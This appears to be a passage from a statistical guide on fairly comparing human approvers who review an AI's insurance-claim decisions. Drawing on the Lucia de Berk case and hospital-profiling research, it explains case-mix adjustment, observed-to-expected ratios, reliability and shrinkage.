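A comparison of this kind helped to convict Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse in the Netherlands. Her difficult childhood and striking personality had made her the subject of gossip at her hospital. When a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital immediately announced that the death was completely unexpected. Officials then identified eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious, and investigators added others from two hospitals where she had worked before. Police arrested her in 2001, according to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021), and she received a life sentence. After an appeal in 2004, she stood convicted of seven murders and three attempted murders.

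The non-statistical evidence included weak toxicological findings for two patients and a diary entry about "a very great secret", which investigators interpreted as sinister. A criminologist also told the court that the probability of so many deaths occurring on her shifts by chance was one in 342 million.

That figure came from multiplying three probabilities, one for each hospital, a method that makes anyone who changes jobs look guilty. A nurse with ordinary experience might have a 50% chance at each hospital of seeing at least as many deaths as she did. Her figure would be one in eight after three hospitals and less than one in a million after 20. Statisticians also criticised the model as unrealistic and the data collection as biased. According to Green and colleagues, the true probability may have been as high as one in 25.

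Even a correct calculation would have tested only whether chance could explain the deaths, and case mix was another possible explanation. De Berk's employers had rated her an excellent nurse, and she quickly qualified for harder tasks. Deaths on her ward rose at about the time she took them on. The hospital had also just decided to move babies with genetic birth defects from intensive to medium care. Green and colleagues add that a conscientious nurse checks her patients more often, so she finds deaths that a less careful colleague would leave for the next shift to find. If they are right, de Berk had more deaths on her record both because she was given harder tasks and because she was conscientious.

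A court acquitted her in 2010. New medical evidence contributed to the acquittal, so we can't tell from the verdict how much of the apparent excess came from case mix.

At her original trial, the judges asked whether her caseload was more difficult than her colleagues' and whether she worked more nights, but she could offer nothing that helped her. Independent experts later found many possible causes that she hadn't thought of. An accused approver is in much the same position. Ben sees his own claims but not Cleo's, so he may not know that his are harder. The insurer has both sets of records and should compare them before asking him to explain himself.

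Green and colleagues recommend that investigators identify possible confounders (anything linked to both the suspect's presence and the outcomes, such as the time of day) and measure their effects before attributing bad outcomes to a person. They also want a panel of experts, independent of the suspect and the employer, to guide the investigation, because administrators may find a "bad apple" easier to accept than a mistake in their own staffing decisions. Before dismissing an approver, the insurer should at least bring in someone who didn't choose the AI or design the routing.

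### What to check before comparing approvers

The insurer can do the first check using only the log of who handled what. For each approver, it tabulates all the claims they handled, including those with no known error, by claim type, AI confidence and model version. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, claim type alone would be enough to rule out a raw comparison, because complex claims make up 10%, 80% and 0% of their claims, respectively. Region and shift are worth adding if the log contains them.

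The insurer should compare case mixes using the claim type recorded before the approver opened each file. An approver who finds a problem in a "routine" claim may relabel it as complex, and her recorded case mix would then partly reflect her own diligence. The insurer should also be careful when comparing AI confidence scores across versions, because a score of 90% from the new version may not indicate the same accuracy as 90% from the old one.

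Checking claim complexity and AI version separately can miss a large difference between approvers' cases. Suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate on complex claims from 10% to 2% and leaves the rate on routine claims at 1%. Two approvers each handle 500 complex and 500 routine claims, and half of each approver's claims come from the old version. If the first approver's complex claims all come from the old version and the second's all come from the new one, the AI will make about 55 errors in the first approver's claims and about 15 in the second's.

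| | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Complex claims | 500 from the old version | 500 from the new version |
| Routine claims | 500 from the new version | 500 from the old version |
| AI errors received | 50 + 5 = 55 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

The two approvers have the same mix of claim types and the same mix of versions, yet the first receives nearly four times as many errors as the second. A table that splits the claims by type and version together would show how their cases differ.

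The insurer also has to decide how large a difference in case mix matters. It can estimate the AI's error rate for each kind of claim from a random audit, then work out how many AI errors each approver probably received. This is more useful than a test of statistical significance. With 1,000 claims each, a difference between 10% and 13% complex claims would be statistically significant, but the two approvers would be expected to receive 19 and 21.7 AI errors. By the condition above, that ratio of 1.14 could reverse the ranking of two approvers only if they miss nearly the same share of errors, such as 40% and 36%.

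Someone should also ask the team leaders how they really assign work. The written rule may be that claims go to whoever is free, while everyone knows the awkward ones go to Ben.

Case mixes can differ without changing a comparison much. In Halter and colleagues' study, physician associates' patients were 1.03 times as likely as GPs' patients to return within two weeks with the same problem. Adjusting for case mix alone changed that ratio only to 1.09, and either ratio could easily have arisen with no real difference between the two groups.

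*Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* (Manda, Gale and colleagues, 2012) covers patients admitted to 128 hospitals in England and Wales with heart attacks and related conditions. The oldest patients were about 14 times as likely to die within 30 days as those under 55, so case mix could have mattered a great deal. Hospitals' raw death rates ranged from 5% to 21%, and after adjustment for age, blood pressure and other risk factors, they still ranged from 4.5% to 19.4%. Chance probably accounts for part of that spread, since three of the five hospitals with the worst adjusted rates had fewer than 100 patients each.

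An approver with a high error count therefore can't assume that her cases explain it. If the checks show that she received far more AI errors than her colleagues, the insurer should set aside the raw ranking and compare the number of errors she passed with the number a reference group would have passed on the same cases.

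## How can case mix be adjusted for, and when does the adjustment fail?

The simplest adjustment is stratification. The insurer sorts its claims into groups of similar cases, called strata, and compares approvers within each group instead of comparing their totals. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, two strata are enough.

| Share of claims that end as passed errors | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
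| Complex | 4% | 3% | No claims |

Cleo, who came second on the raw rates, does worst in the only row where she has claims. The method stops working when the insurer tries to account for many features. Two claim types, ten bands of AI confidence, six model versions and five regions make 600 strata, so an approver with 1,000 claims would have fewer than two in each on average.

### Expected errors and the O/E ratio

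Indirect standardisation combines the strata into a single number for each approver. The insurer first chooses a reference group, such as its other experienced approvers, and finds how often they pass errors on each kind of claim. Suppose they pass errors on 0.4% of routine claims and 4% of complex ones, as they would if they detected 60% of the AI's errors. The insurer then applies those rates to each approver's claims to get E, the number of errors the reference group would have passed on the same work. Dividing O, the number the approver actually passed, by E gives the observed-to-expected ratio.

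| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on routine claims | 900 × 0.4% = 3.6 | 200 × 0.4% = 0.8 | 1,000 × 0.4% = 4 |
| Expected on complex claims | 100 × 4% = 4 | 800 × 4% = 32 | 0 |
| Expected passed errors (E) | 7.6 | 32.8 | 4 |
| Observed passed errors (O) | 7.6 | 24.6 | 10 |
| O/E | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The ranking now matches their skill. Ben passes a quarter fewer errors than the reference group would have, and Cleo passes two and a half times as many. The insurer has to count errors the same way for everyone, including the reference group, and allow the same time for errors to surface.

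Adjusting for case mix can widen the differences between approvers, though managers may expect it to narrow them. *Improving quality of stroke care through benchmarking center performance* reports that adjustment more than doubled the variance in patient outcomes between 17 centres, from 0.040 to 0.086. Some of the centres with harder patients had presumably been doing better work than their raw results suggested, as Ben had.

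### Comparing one ratio with another

An O/E ratio compares an approver with the reference group on the approver's own cases. Comparing two approvers' ratios is riskier, because the two ratios weight the strata differently. In *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients*, Nguyen, Qian and colleagues (2023) advise against comparing two hospitals this way unless they have the same case mix.

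*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals with the same death rates within each patient group, 3% for urgent patients and 4% for the rest. The national rates in the example are 6% and 2%. On a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected, the hospital with few urgent patients scores 136 and the one with many scores 61.

The same thing could happen at the insurer. Suppose two new approvers each let errors through on 0.8% of routine claims and 2% of complex ones, which is worse than the reference group on routine work and better on complex work. The one with Ana's caseload would have an O/E of 1.21, and the one with Ben's would have an O/E of 0.54.

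In real data the distortion may be small. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital changed category. But the share of urgent patients ranged only from 38% to 76% across those hospitals, while the share of complex claims ranges from 0% to 80% across the insurer's three approvers. The insurer should therefore check each approver's ratio for each kind of claim before relying on the overall ratio. Ben's is 0.75 for both kinds, so his overall ratio describes him fairly.

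### The attributable share

If Cleo passed 10 errors and the reference group would have passed 4, then 6 of hers are excess. As a share of all the errors she passed, that is

(O − E) / O = (10 − 4) / 10 = 60%

This attributable share is 0% for Ana. It is negative for Ben, because the reference group would have passed a third more errors than he did.

The calculation doesn't show which six of Cleo's ten errors are the excess ones. All ten may have been equally hard to catch, with a reference approver having a 60% chance of catching each. Or six may have been obvious and four impossible to see from the file. The average chance is 60% in both cases, but in the second, a reference approver would have had a 100% chance of catching each of the six obvious errors and a 0% chance of catching the other four.

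An O/E above 2 always gives an attributable share above 50%, but a manager would be wrong to conclude that each of Cleo's errors was therefore more likely than not her fault. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a similar mistake in medicine, where people confuse the excess rate of disease among exposed people with the probability that the exposure caused one person's illness. If an error were picked at random from Cleo's ten without looking at its file, 60% would be a reasonable estimate of the probability that it was her fault. For a particular claim, the file contains much better evidence than the average does.

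The attributable share is also a net figure, so it can hide errors by an approver who looks average. Suppose the errors Ana notices are unrelated to the ones the reference group would notice. A reference approver would have caught about 4.6 of the 7.6 errors she passed, which is more than half. But Ana catches another 4.6 that the reference approver would have passed, so her attributable share is zero. Cleo's share has no such offset, because Cleo catches nothing.

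Epidemiologists have a related problem when they estimate the share of cases that an exposure helped to cause. *Causal models in epidemiology* cites 1988 work by Greenland and Robins on the usual formula, which generally understates this share by an unknown amount. The main reason is that an exposure may bring forward an illness that the person would have developed later anyway. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes "excess" cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from the larger group of "etiologic" cases, in which the exposure played any causal role.

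### From strata to a regression model

When there are too many features for a table, a regression model can estimate the effect of each one from all the claims together. A common form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = *a*ᵢ + *b*₁ × complex + *b*₂ × AI confidence + *b*₃ × new version

where *p* is the chance that a claim ends as a passed error. The *b* terms measure how much each feature of the claim changes that chance, and *a*ᵢ is a separate effect for approver *i*. To find an approver's expected errors, the insurer replaces her *a*ᵢ with that of the median approver, calculates *p* for each of her claims, and adds up the results. E then estimates how many errors a typical colleague would have passed on those claims.

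The insurer could instead leave out the separate effects and estimate the rates from everybody's pooled claims. With only Ana, Ben and Cleo, the pooled rates would be 0.68% for routine claims and 3.1% for complex ones.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E with the reference rates above | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| O/E with the three approvers' pooled rates | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.48 |

Ana now appears better than Ben. Ben handled 800 of the 900 complex claims, so the pooled rate for complex claims is mostly his own, and the insurer is comparing him largely with himself. Cleo's unread approvals have also raised the rate for routine claims, which makes Ana look better. A model with separate effects for approvers and claim types avoids this by measuring the gap between routine and complex claims within each approver's work. Ana and Ben both pass errors about ten times as often on complex claims,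 so the model can attribute that gap to the claims and the remaining differences to the approvers.

The model also needs a term for any combination of features where the effect of one depends on the other. In the earlier example, the AI update improved results only on complex claims, so a model with only separate terms for claim type and version would estimate the risk incorrectly.

### What to adjust for

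An adjustment should include features of the case that were fixed before the approver acted and that affect how likely an error is to get past her. For the insurer, these are mainly the claim type on arrival, the AI's confidence and the model version. According to *Case‐Mix Adjustment of Multidimensional Patient‐Reported Outcomes to Assess Hospital Performance*, the official adjustment for comparing English hospitals on knee replacements similarly includes the patient's age, sex, long-standing conditions, duration of symptoms and health before the operation.

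The adjustment should leave out anything the approver influences. Suppose the insurer adjusts for review time, and anyone who spends five seconds on a claim misses any error in it. Cleo spends five seconds on every claim. Her expected errors rise from 4 to 10, so her O/E falls from 2.5 to 1.0, which is average. The insurer has compared her only with colleagues at their most careless, which hides the carelessness it wanted to detect. Adjusting for the notes an approver writes causes the same problem, because people who review a claim carefully tend to write more.

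Some features are harder to classify because whether to adjust for them depends on what the insurer wants to know. The daily quota is fixed before the approver opens a file and she has no say in it, so the model should include it if the question is whether she was at fault. Adjusting for experience compares a novice with other novices, which is sensible when deciding whether to blame her but unhelpful when deciding whether she needs training. Healthcare offers no standard list of variables to copy. Sibert, Pfaff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies in *Different Approaches for Case-Mix Adjustment of Patient-Reported Outcomes to Compare Healthcare Providers* and found that the choice of variables differed considerably. One study adjusted for how long surgeons had been in practice.

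People may also take an adjustment as permission to give some groups worse care, an ethical objection that *Case-mix Adjustment of Patient Reported Experience Measures (PREMs)* describes. At the insurer, customers with complex claims suffer passed errors ten times as often as other customers, even when their approver has an O/E of 1.0. This is a good reason to publish the unadjusted rates for each type of claim alongside the adjusted figures, but not to blame Ben for those rates.

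### Difficulty that nobody recorded

The insurer can only adjust for what its log contains. If the team leader sends the most awkward fire claims to Ben, they will still be logged as "complex", and the adjustment will compare him with colleagues whose "complex" claims were easier. Manda and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, noting that the choice of variables affects which hospitals look unusual.

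Statisticians test adjustments on simulated data because it is seldom possible to tell from real data which providers are truly bad. In *Performance characteristics of profiling methods and the impact of inadequate case-mix adjustment*, Chen, Şentürk and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 healthcare providers at a time, 25 of them truly worse than the rest. Fifteen patient characteristics affected the chance of returning to hospital, and about 27% of patients returned. The researchers then checked how many of the 25 would be flagged by each of two kinds of model. A fixed-effects model estimates each provider's effect separately. A random-effects model treats the effects as draws from one bell curve, which pulls the estimates towards the average.

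| Characteristics adjusted for | Truly worse providers flagged, fixed effects | Truly worse providers flagged, random effects |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 62.3% | 41.2% |
| Two of the weaker ones | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| None | 25.9% | 1.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues summarise the loss in ability to find the worse providers under limited adjustment as more than 30%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the fixed-effects model lost about half of that ability and the random-effects model lost over nine tenths. Adding eight more of the weaker characteristics didn't help the random-effects model, because the five strongest were still missing. An insurer that adjusts for many minor characteristics but omits the strongest may therefore achieve very little.

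The simulation probably understates the danger of incomplete adjustment for approvers. Chen and colleagues gave every provider the same mix of patients on average, so leaving patient characteristics out of the adjustment mostly hid bad providers and did not make particular good ones look bad. When a team leader routes hard claims to the best approver, an incomplete adjustment can hide bad approvers and also make the best one look bad.

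### What happens when the adjustment is perfect

Even a complete adjustment leaves many mistakes. *Outlier classification performance of risk adjustment methods when profiling multiple providers* (Brakenhoff, Roes and colleagues, 2018) simulated between 10 and 50 providers using the characteristics of 25,114 Dutch heart-surgery patients. Every model included all the characteristics that affected both where patients went and whether they died. In most scenarios, a fifth of the providers were true outliers, meaning they were better or worse than normal.

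| | Fixed effects | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| True outliers flagged | About 75% | About 15% |
| Normal providers correctly left alone | About 75% | Over 90% |
| Flagged providers that were true outliers | About 30% | About 90% |

The 30% looks slightly low, since the other two figures in that column give about 43% when a fifth of providers are outliers. With either figure, most of the providers that the fixed-effects model flagged were normal. The random-effects model flagged few normal providers but missed about 85% of the outliers. It also had an advantage because the researchers generated the data in a way that matched its assumptions.

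Brakenhoff and colleagues also tried propensity scores, which estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics was to go to each provider. Adding these scores to a random-effects model worked as well as adding the characteristics themselves. Using the scores to reweight patients worked no better and often worse.

Both models did worse when deaths were rare. At a death rate of 3%, the fixed-effects model found under 40% of the outliers and the random-effects model no more than 10%. Passed errors at the insurer are about that rare on complex claims and much rarer on routine ones. Neither model is accurate enough to support an accusation, although a fixed-effects model may still help decide whose files to read first.

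### Badly measured features

A log may include the right feature but have the wrong values for it. In *Impact of case-mix measurement error on estimation and inference in profiling*, Şentürk, Chen and colleagues (2020) added recording errors to data on simulated dialysis patients. The share of truly worse providers that were flagged fell from 85.9% to 64.1% with the fixed-effects model, and from 79.1% to 37.8% with the random-effects model. The errors did not bias the standardised ratios on average, which the researchers give as a reason to keep using the ratios.

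The insurer can't rely on that reassurance, because these simulated providers also had the same average case mix. Suppose someone logs a random 20% of complex claims as routine. If half of the reference group's claims are complex, the mislabelled ones raise its rate on "routine" claims from 0.4% to 1%.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E with correct labels | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| O/E with 20% of complex claims logged as routine | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

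Ana overtakes Ben, and Cleo looks average although she never reads a claim. The labelling errors alone have restored much of the distortion that the adjustment was supposed to remove, without any cheating or favouritism.

The way claims are labeled can also change over time. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* notes that hospitals' ratios are sensitive to differences in coding quality, and that some changes over time came mainly from expected deaths, not actual ones. If Cleo's team began to log 100 of her routine claims as complex, her expected errors would rise from 4 to 7.6 and her O/E would fall from 2.5 to 1.3, even if she caught no more errors than before. The insurer should therefore check whether a change in O/E comes from observed or expected errors.

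### Approvers with no cases in common

Cleo has never handled a complex claim, so her O/E of 2.5 reflects only routine ones. This becomes a serious problem with direct standardisation, the main alternative to the O/E, in which the insurer applies each approver's own error rates to one standard mix of claims so that the results are comparable between approvers. In the standard mix of all 3,000 claims, 70% are routine and 30% complex. Ana would pass errors on 1.48% of them and Ben on 1.11%. Cleo has no rate for complex claims. Her figure is 0.7% if the insurer skips them and 1.0% if it rescales the weights to make up for the gap, so she ranks first, with the lowest error rate, either way.

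Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give a similar example, in which one hospital looks 20% better than another because it admits no children, although it does 20% worse with every group that both treat. They propose grouping patients by predicted risk instead of by type, so an old patient with a planned operation and a younger emergency patient may fall into the same band. In their data on 146 English hospitals, every hospital lacked some types of patient. Two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method. But the new method requires every provider to have cases in every band, and all of Cleo's claims are low-risk.

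A regression model will produce a figure for Cleo anyway. Given her record on routine claims and the gap that Ana and Ben show between the two types, it would predict that she passes errors in about 9% of complex claims, which happens to be close to the true figure of 10%. The prediction would be the same if she ignored windscreen claims out of boredom but read every fire claim twice. *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* (Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues, 2014) studies "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of outcomes with a model of who receives which cases and so depend less on this kind of extrapolation. No method can recover evidence about complex claims when Cleo has never seen any, but assigning her some would provide it.

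In the extreme case, one approver handles all the shipping claims and nothing else. If the insurer uses its own records as the reference, her expected errors will equal her observed errors, and her observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) will be 1.0 however well or badly she works.

### A careless reference group

*Benchmarking survival outcomes* distinguishes absolute benchmarks, based on an external target, from relative ones, based on the overall average. An observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio based on colleagues' results is relative, so an approver who is as careless as their colleagues can still score 1.0.

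Suppose the reference group approves everything unread. It then passes errors on 1% of routine claims and 10% of complex ones, and the O/E ratios become 0.4 for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and 1.0 for Cleo. The order is still right, but Cleo appears to be doing a normal job. Conversely, a competent approver in an exceptionally good team may have an O/E of 2.

The insurer can guard against this by estimating the AI's own error rate from a random audit. If that rate implies 10 errors among Cleo's claims and she passed 10, she probably caught almost none. The insurer could also set a target in advance, such as detecting half of all errors. Cleo's expected count would then be 5 and her O/E 2.0, however many errors her colleagues missed.

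### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

An accused approver can always say that her cases were harder in some way the log doesn't show. A sensitivity analysis tests this defence by calculating how large the hidden difference would have to be to explain her whole record. Suppose that some claims have an unrecorded feature, such as a forged invoice, which makes a passed error *R* times as likely whoever handles the claim. If the feature is present in a share *p*₁ of her claims and *p*₀ of the reference group's, an approver who is no worse than the reference group will have an O/E of

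(1 + *p*₁(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*R* − 1))

For Cleo, this has to reach 2.5.

| Share of Cleo's claims with the feature | Share of the reference group's | Required *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 3 |
| 50% | 10% | 7 |
| 30% | 10% | 31 |
| 50% | 20% | No value is large enough |

The last row illustrates a general limit. The supplement to *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* proves that a hidden factor can explain away an association only if it is at least as strongly associated with both the exposure and the disease as they are with each other. For Cleo, the feature must be at least 2.5 times as common in her claims as in the reference group's, and it must make a passed error at least 2.5 times as likely. But if the two figures are equal, each has to be about 4.4, even when every one of her claims has the feature.

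Whether such a feature is plausible depends on how the insurer assigns work. Cleo is unlikely to have received five times her share of forged invoices if routine claims go to whoever is free, but she easily could have if she handles all the claims from one repair garage.

An unrecorded feature could much more easily account for a smaller excess. For an approver with an O/E of 1.2, a feature present in half of her claims and 30% of the reference group's would explain the whole excess if it made a passed error about 2.4 times as likely. Complexity, which the insurer does record, makes a passed error ten times as likely, so it would not be surprising if an unrecorded feature had an effect of that size. The calculation can't show whether such a feature exists, so someone has to look for it in a random sample of her claims and her colleagues'.

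## How many cases does it take to tell one approver from another?

An approver with an O/E of 2.5 may just have had bad luck. The invented approvers have so far passed exactly as many errors as their detection rates imply, but real counts vary by chance. If the reference group would pass an average of 4 errors on a set of claims, an equally good approver might pass 2 one year and 7 the next.

When errors are rare and independent, the chance of passing exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution,

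P(*k*) = e^(−E) × E^*k* / *k*!

where E is the expected number. With E = 4, an approver no worse than the reference group passes between 1 and 8 errors 96% of the time, so her O/E can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 2. She passes 10 or more with a probability of 0.8%.

Cleo passed 10 errors. If the insurer already suspected her for another reason and checked only her, that would be fairly strong evidence that she is worse than the reference group. The evidence is much weaker if the insurer noticed her because she had the worst record among 100 approvers with similar claims. Even if all 100 were as good as the reference group, about one on average would reach 10 errors by luck, and the chance that at least one would is 56%.

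Ben's good record could also be luck. The reference group would have passed 32.8 errors on his claims, and he passed about 25. An approver only as good as the group would do that well about one time in ten.

Luck matters most for people with few cases. If every approver lets errors through on 1% of claims in the long run, 37% of those with 100 claims will have a perfect record, and 8% will have an observed rate of 3% or more. Nearly all approvers with 3,500 claims will have observed rates between 0.6% and 1.4%. A ranking of the whole staff would therefore put newcomers and part-timers at both the top and the bottom.

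### Reliability

The reliability of approvers' error rates, like that of the hospital-death reviews, is the share of their variation that reflects real differences:

reliability = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w² / *n*)

where σ_b² is the variance of the approvers' true rates, σ_w² is the variance of the result of a single case, and *n* is the number of cases per approver. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, σ_w² is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average rate.

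Suppose approvers pass errors on 1% of claims on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Then σ_b² is 0.000025 and σ_w² is 0.0099, which is 396 times as large. Reliability therefore reaches 0.5 at 396 claims per approver.

| Reliability | Claims per approver | Pairs of approvers ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 396 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 924 | 18% |
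| 0.9 | 3,564 | 10% |

The last column assumes that true rates and chance errors both follow bell curves, so it is only a rough guide. Even at a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, the insurer would be wrong almost one time in five if it picked two approvers at random and called the one with the higher rate worse.

An approver who handles 40 claims a day gets through 924 in about five weeks, but a claim counts toward the 924 only if the insurer knows whether the decision was right. Auditing 924 claims at 20 minutes each would take 308 hours per approver. If the insurer relied on appeals instead, and appeals revealed 30% of each approver's errors, it would need about 3,100 claims per approver to reach the same reliability.

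The required number also depends heavily on how common passed errors are and how much approvers really differ.

| Average rate of passed errors | Standard deviation of true rates | Claims for 0.7 | Claims for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 points | 224 | 864 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 924 | 3,564 |
| 1% | 0.25 points | 3,696 | 14,256 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 9,324 | 35,964 |

Approvers are harder to tell apart when the AI makes fewer errors. If the AI's errors become a tenth as common and each approver's error rate falls in proportion, the insurer needs about ten times as many claims to distinguish between approvers.

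### What reliability leaves out

*Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* (Nieser and Harris, 2024) gives two other definitions of reliability that are equivalent under simple assumptions. One is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same people, and the other is the squared correlation between their true and measured performance. A reliability of 0.7 therefore means a correlation of about 0.84 between approvers' true and measured rates.

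None of these definitions requires that the differences come from skill. Ben's raw error rate was over three times Ana's because his claims were harder. If the team leader keeps assigning work the same way, that gap will reappear every year, and the raw rates will look highly reliable. Nieser and Harris warn that inadequate adjustment for case mix can inflate reliability. The insurer should adjust for case mix before it calculates reliability, even if this lowers the figure.

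Estimates of reliability also depend on the method of calculation. Nieser and Harris compared 14 methods on data from US veterans' medical centres. One measure was the share of patients newly flagged as at high risk of suicide for whom staff documented a safety plan in time. With a median of 116 patients per centre, the estimates of its reliability ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. When the researchers kept only a random fifth of the patients, the estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.62. For two measures of antidepressant treatment, with a median of 651 patients per centre, every estimate was above 0.93.

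Some of the methods use a provider's own rate to estimate how much luck affected it. A rate of 0% then appears unaffected by luck, and the provider gets a reliability of exactly 1. At the insurer, a newcomer with 20 claims and no known errors would seem to have a perfectly reliable record.

Nieser and Harris prefer to estimate reliability by randomly splitting each provider's cases into halves, measuring how well the halves agree, and correcting for the smaller samples with the Spearman–Brown formula. They repeat this many times and average the results, because a single split can be misleading. The method makes few assumptions and generally gave lower reliability estimates in their data, which is safer for an employer considering discipline. But they add that even high reliability across a group doesn't mean that any two members can be told apart.

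### Doctors with too few cases

Health insurers in the United States have used cost profiles to steer patients towards cheaper doctors. In *Physician Cost Profiling*, Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues (2010) tested such profiles on two years of claims from four Massachusetts health plans. They grouped the claims into episodes, such as treatment for one urinary tract infection, and assigned each episode to a doctor. Median reliability ranged from 0.05 for vascular surgeons to 0.79 for gastroenterologists and for ear, nose and throat specialists. Overall, 59% of doctors had scores with reliability below 0.7.

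Adams and colleagues then imagined an insurance plan that labelled the cheapest quarter of doctors "lower cost", and estimated that it would misclassify 22% of all doctors. If a quarter of the doctors really were lower-cost, a plan that gave nobody the label would do only slightly worse, misclassifying 25%.

Cost profiles have an advantage over error counts because every episode has a cost, while most approved claims add no errors to the count. Death rates among surgeons' patients are a closer parallel to error counts. England's National Health Service began publishing these rates for individual surgeons in June 2013, and Kate Walker and colleagues calculated how many operations a surgeon would need to do before poor performance became visible.

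According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), heart surgeons perform around 100 procedures a year, but bowel cancer surgeons typically perform around 10. The median bowel cancer caseload would have to be ten times as high to identify even six out of ten truly poor surgeons. With three years of data, about three quarters of hip fracture and heart surgeons had done enough operations for that detection rate, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons had.

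*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar conclusion from the published figures. The median colon cancer surgeon had 55 cases over three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. At that volume, the data would identify only about 20% of surgeons whose patients died at three times the normal rate. Identifying 90% of them would take more than 200 cases each. For thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients died, a whole career would probably be too short to identify a surgeon with five times the normal death rate.

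In the published data, every surgeon but one across six procedures had an acceptable rating, which did not surprise Harrison and colleagues. Walker's team warned that such results could lead to "false complacency". An organisation that finds no bad approvers in a small set of data has learned very little about its approvers.

The same calculation for the insurer uses the reference group's rates of 0.4% on routine claims and 4% on complex ones. Suppose the insurer flags an approver when a colleague with those rates would have less than a 2.5% chance of passing that many errors.

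| Claims handled | Expected errors | Errors needed for a flag | Chance of flagging someone who passes twice as many errors as expected | Chance of flagging someone who passes 2.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 routine | 4 | 9 | 41% | 67% |
| 3,000 routine, or 300 complex | 12 | 20 | 82% | 98% |

For routine claims, the last column describes approvers like Cleo, who never look at the file. After 1,000 claims, one in three of them would still not be flagged.

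Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that happen more often, so the insurer could learn more about the same approvers by counting every wrong payment instead of only the large ones. It could also use several years of data, but the AI and the approvers may change over that time.

Pooling approvers into teams gives larger samples, but it measures the team rather than the individual approver. Mehrotra, Adams and Thomas (2010), in *Cost profiles*, found that profiles of physician groups were more reliable than those of individual physicians, but that a group's profile poorly predicted how its members performed. A high error rate for the fire-claims team is a good reason to examine how that team works, but it isn't evidence against any particular member.

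### Shrinkage

If an approver has few cases, the group's average may be a better guide to her true rate than her own record is. Shrinkage combines the two, giving her own record more weight as its reliability rises:

estimated rate = reliability × own rate + (1 − reliability) × group average

In the group with an average rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an approver passed 3 errors in 100 claims, a rate of 3%. With 100 claims, reliability is 100 / (100 + 396), or 0.20, so her estimated rate is 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 1% = 1.4%. A colleague with the same 3% rate over 3,564 claims has an estimate of 2.8%, because the longer record is much less likely to be luck.

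The random-effects models in the simulations of case-mix adjustment apply this shrinkage automatically. On average, shrinkage makes estimates much more accurate. For approvers with 100 claims each, the typical error falls from 1 percentage point to 0.45. Most of that improvement comes from the group average, because assuming that everyone's rate is 1%, without looking at individual records, would give a typical error of 0.5 points.

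With so few cases, shrinkage can remove nearly all the visible differences. Wedekind, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, compared death rates among sepsis patients at 1,174 German hospitals, which averaged about 30 patients each. After adjustment for risk, the middle half of the hospitals had 90-day death rates between 44.3% and 65.5%. Shrinkage narrowed that range to between 50.7% and 55.9%. The hospitals may still differ by more than that, because shrunken estimates vary less than the true rates.

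For the same reason, shrinkage can hide bad performers who have few cases. Suppose the insurer investigates anyone whose estimated error rate is above 2%. An approver with 100 claims would be investigated after 3 errors if the insurer used her raw error rate, but only after 6 if it used her shrunken rate.

| True rate of the approver | Chance of investigation using her own rate | Chance of investigation using the shrunken rate |
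|---|---|---|
| 1% (average) | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 3% | 58% | 8% |

Nguyen and colleagues object to using shrinkage to search for poor performers. Shrinkage minimises the average error across all providers, but separate estimates are more accurate for the few exceptionally good or bad providers, whom such a search is meant to find. They also point out that shrinkage offers little benefit when outcomes are common.

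The objection is sound for a search, but the raw rate still isn't good evidence against anyone. Among 200 approvers with 100 claims each, a rule that flags 8% of average performers will lead to about 16 needless investigations. The insurer could use the shrunken rate to predict how many errors someone will pass next year, and the raw rate, with its margin of error, to choose files to reread. If an approver has only 100 claims, the insurer should record "not enough data" for her.

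### Funnel plots and overdispersion

A funnel plot shows each approver's O/E along with how much luck could have affected it. The horizontal axis is the expected number of errors, the vertical axis is the O/E, and a line at 1 marks average performance. Curves above and below that line mark the range that chance alone would usually produce. They are roughly at

1 ± 1.96 / √E

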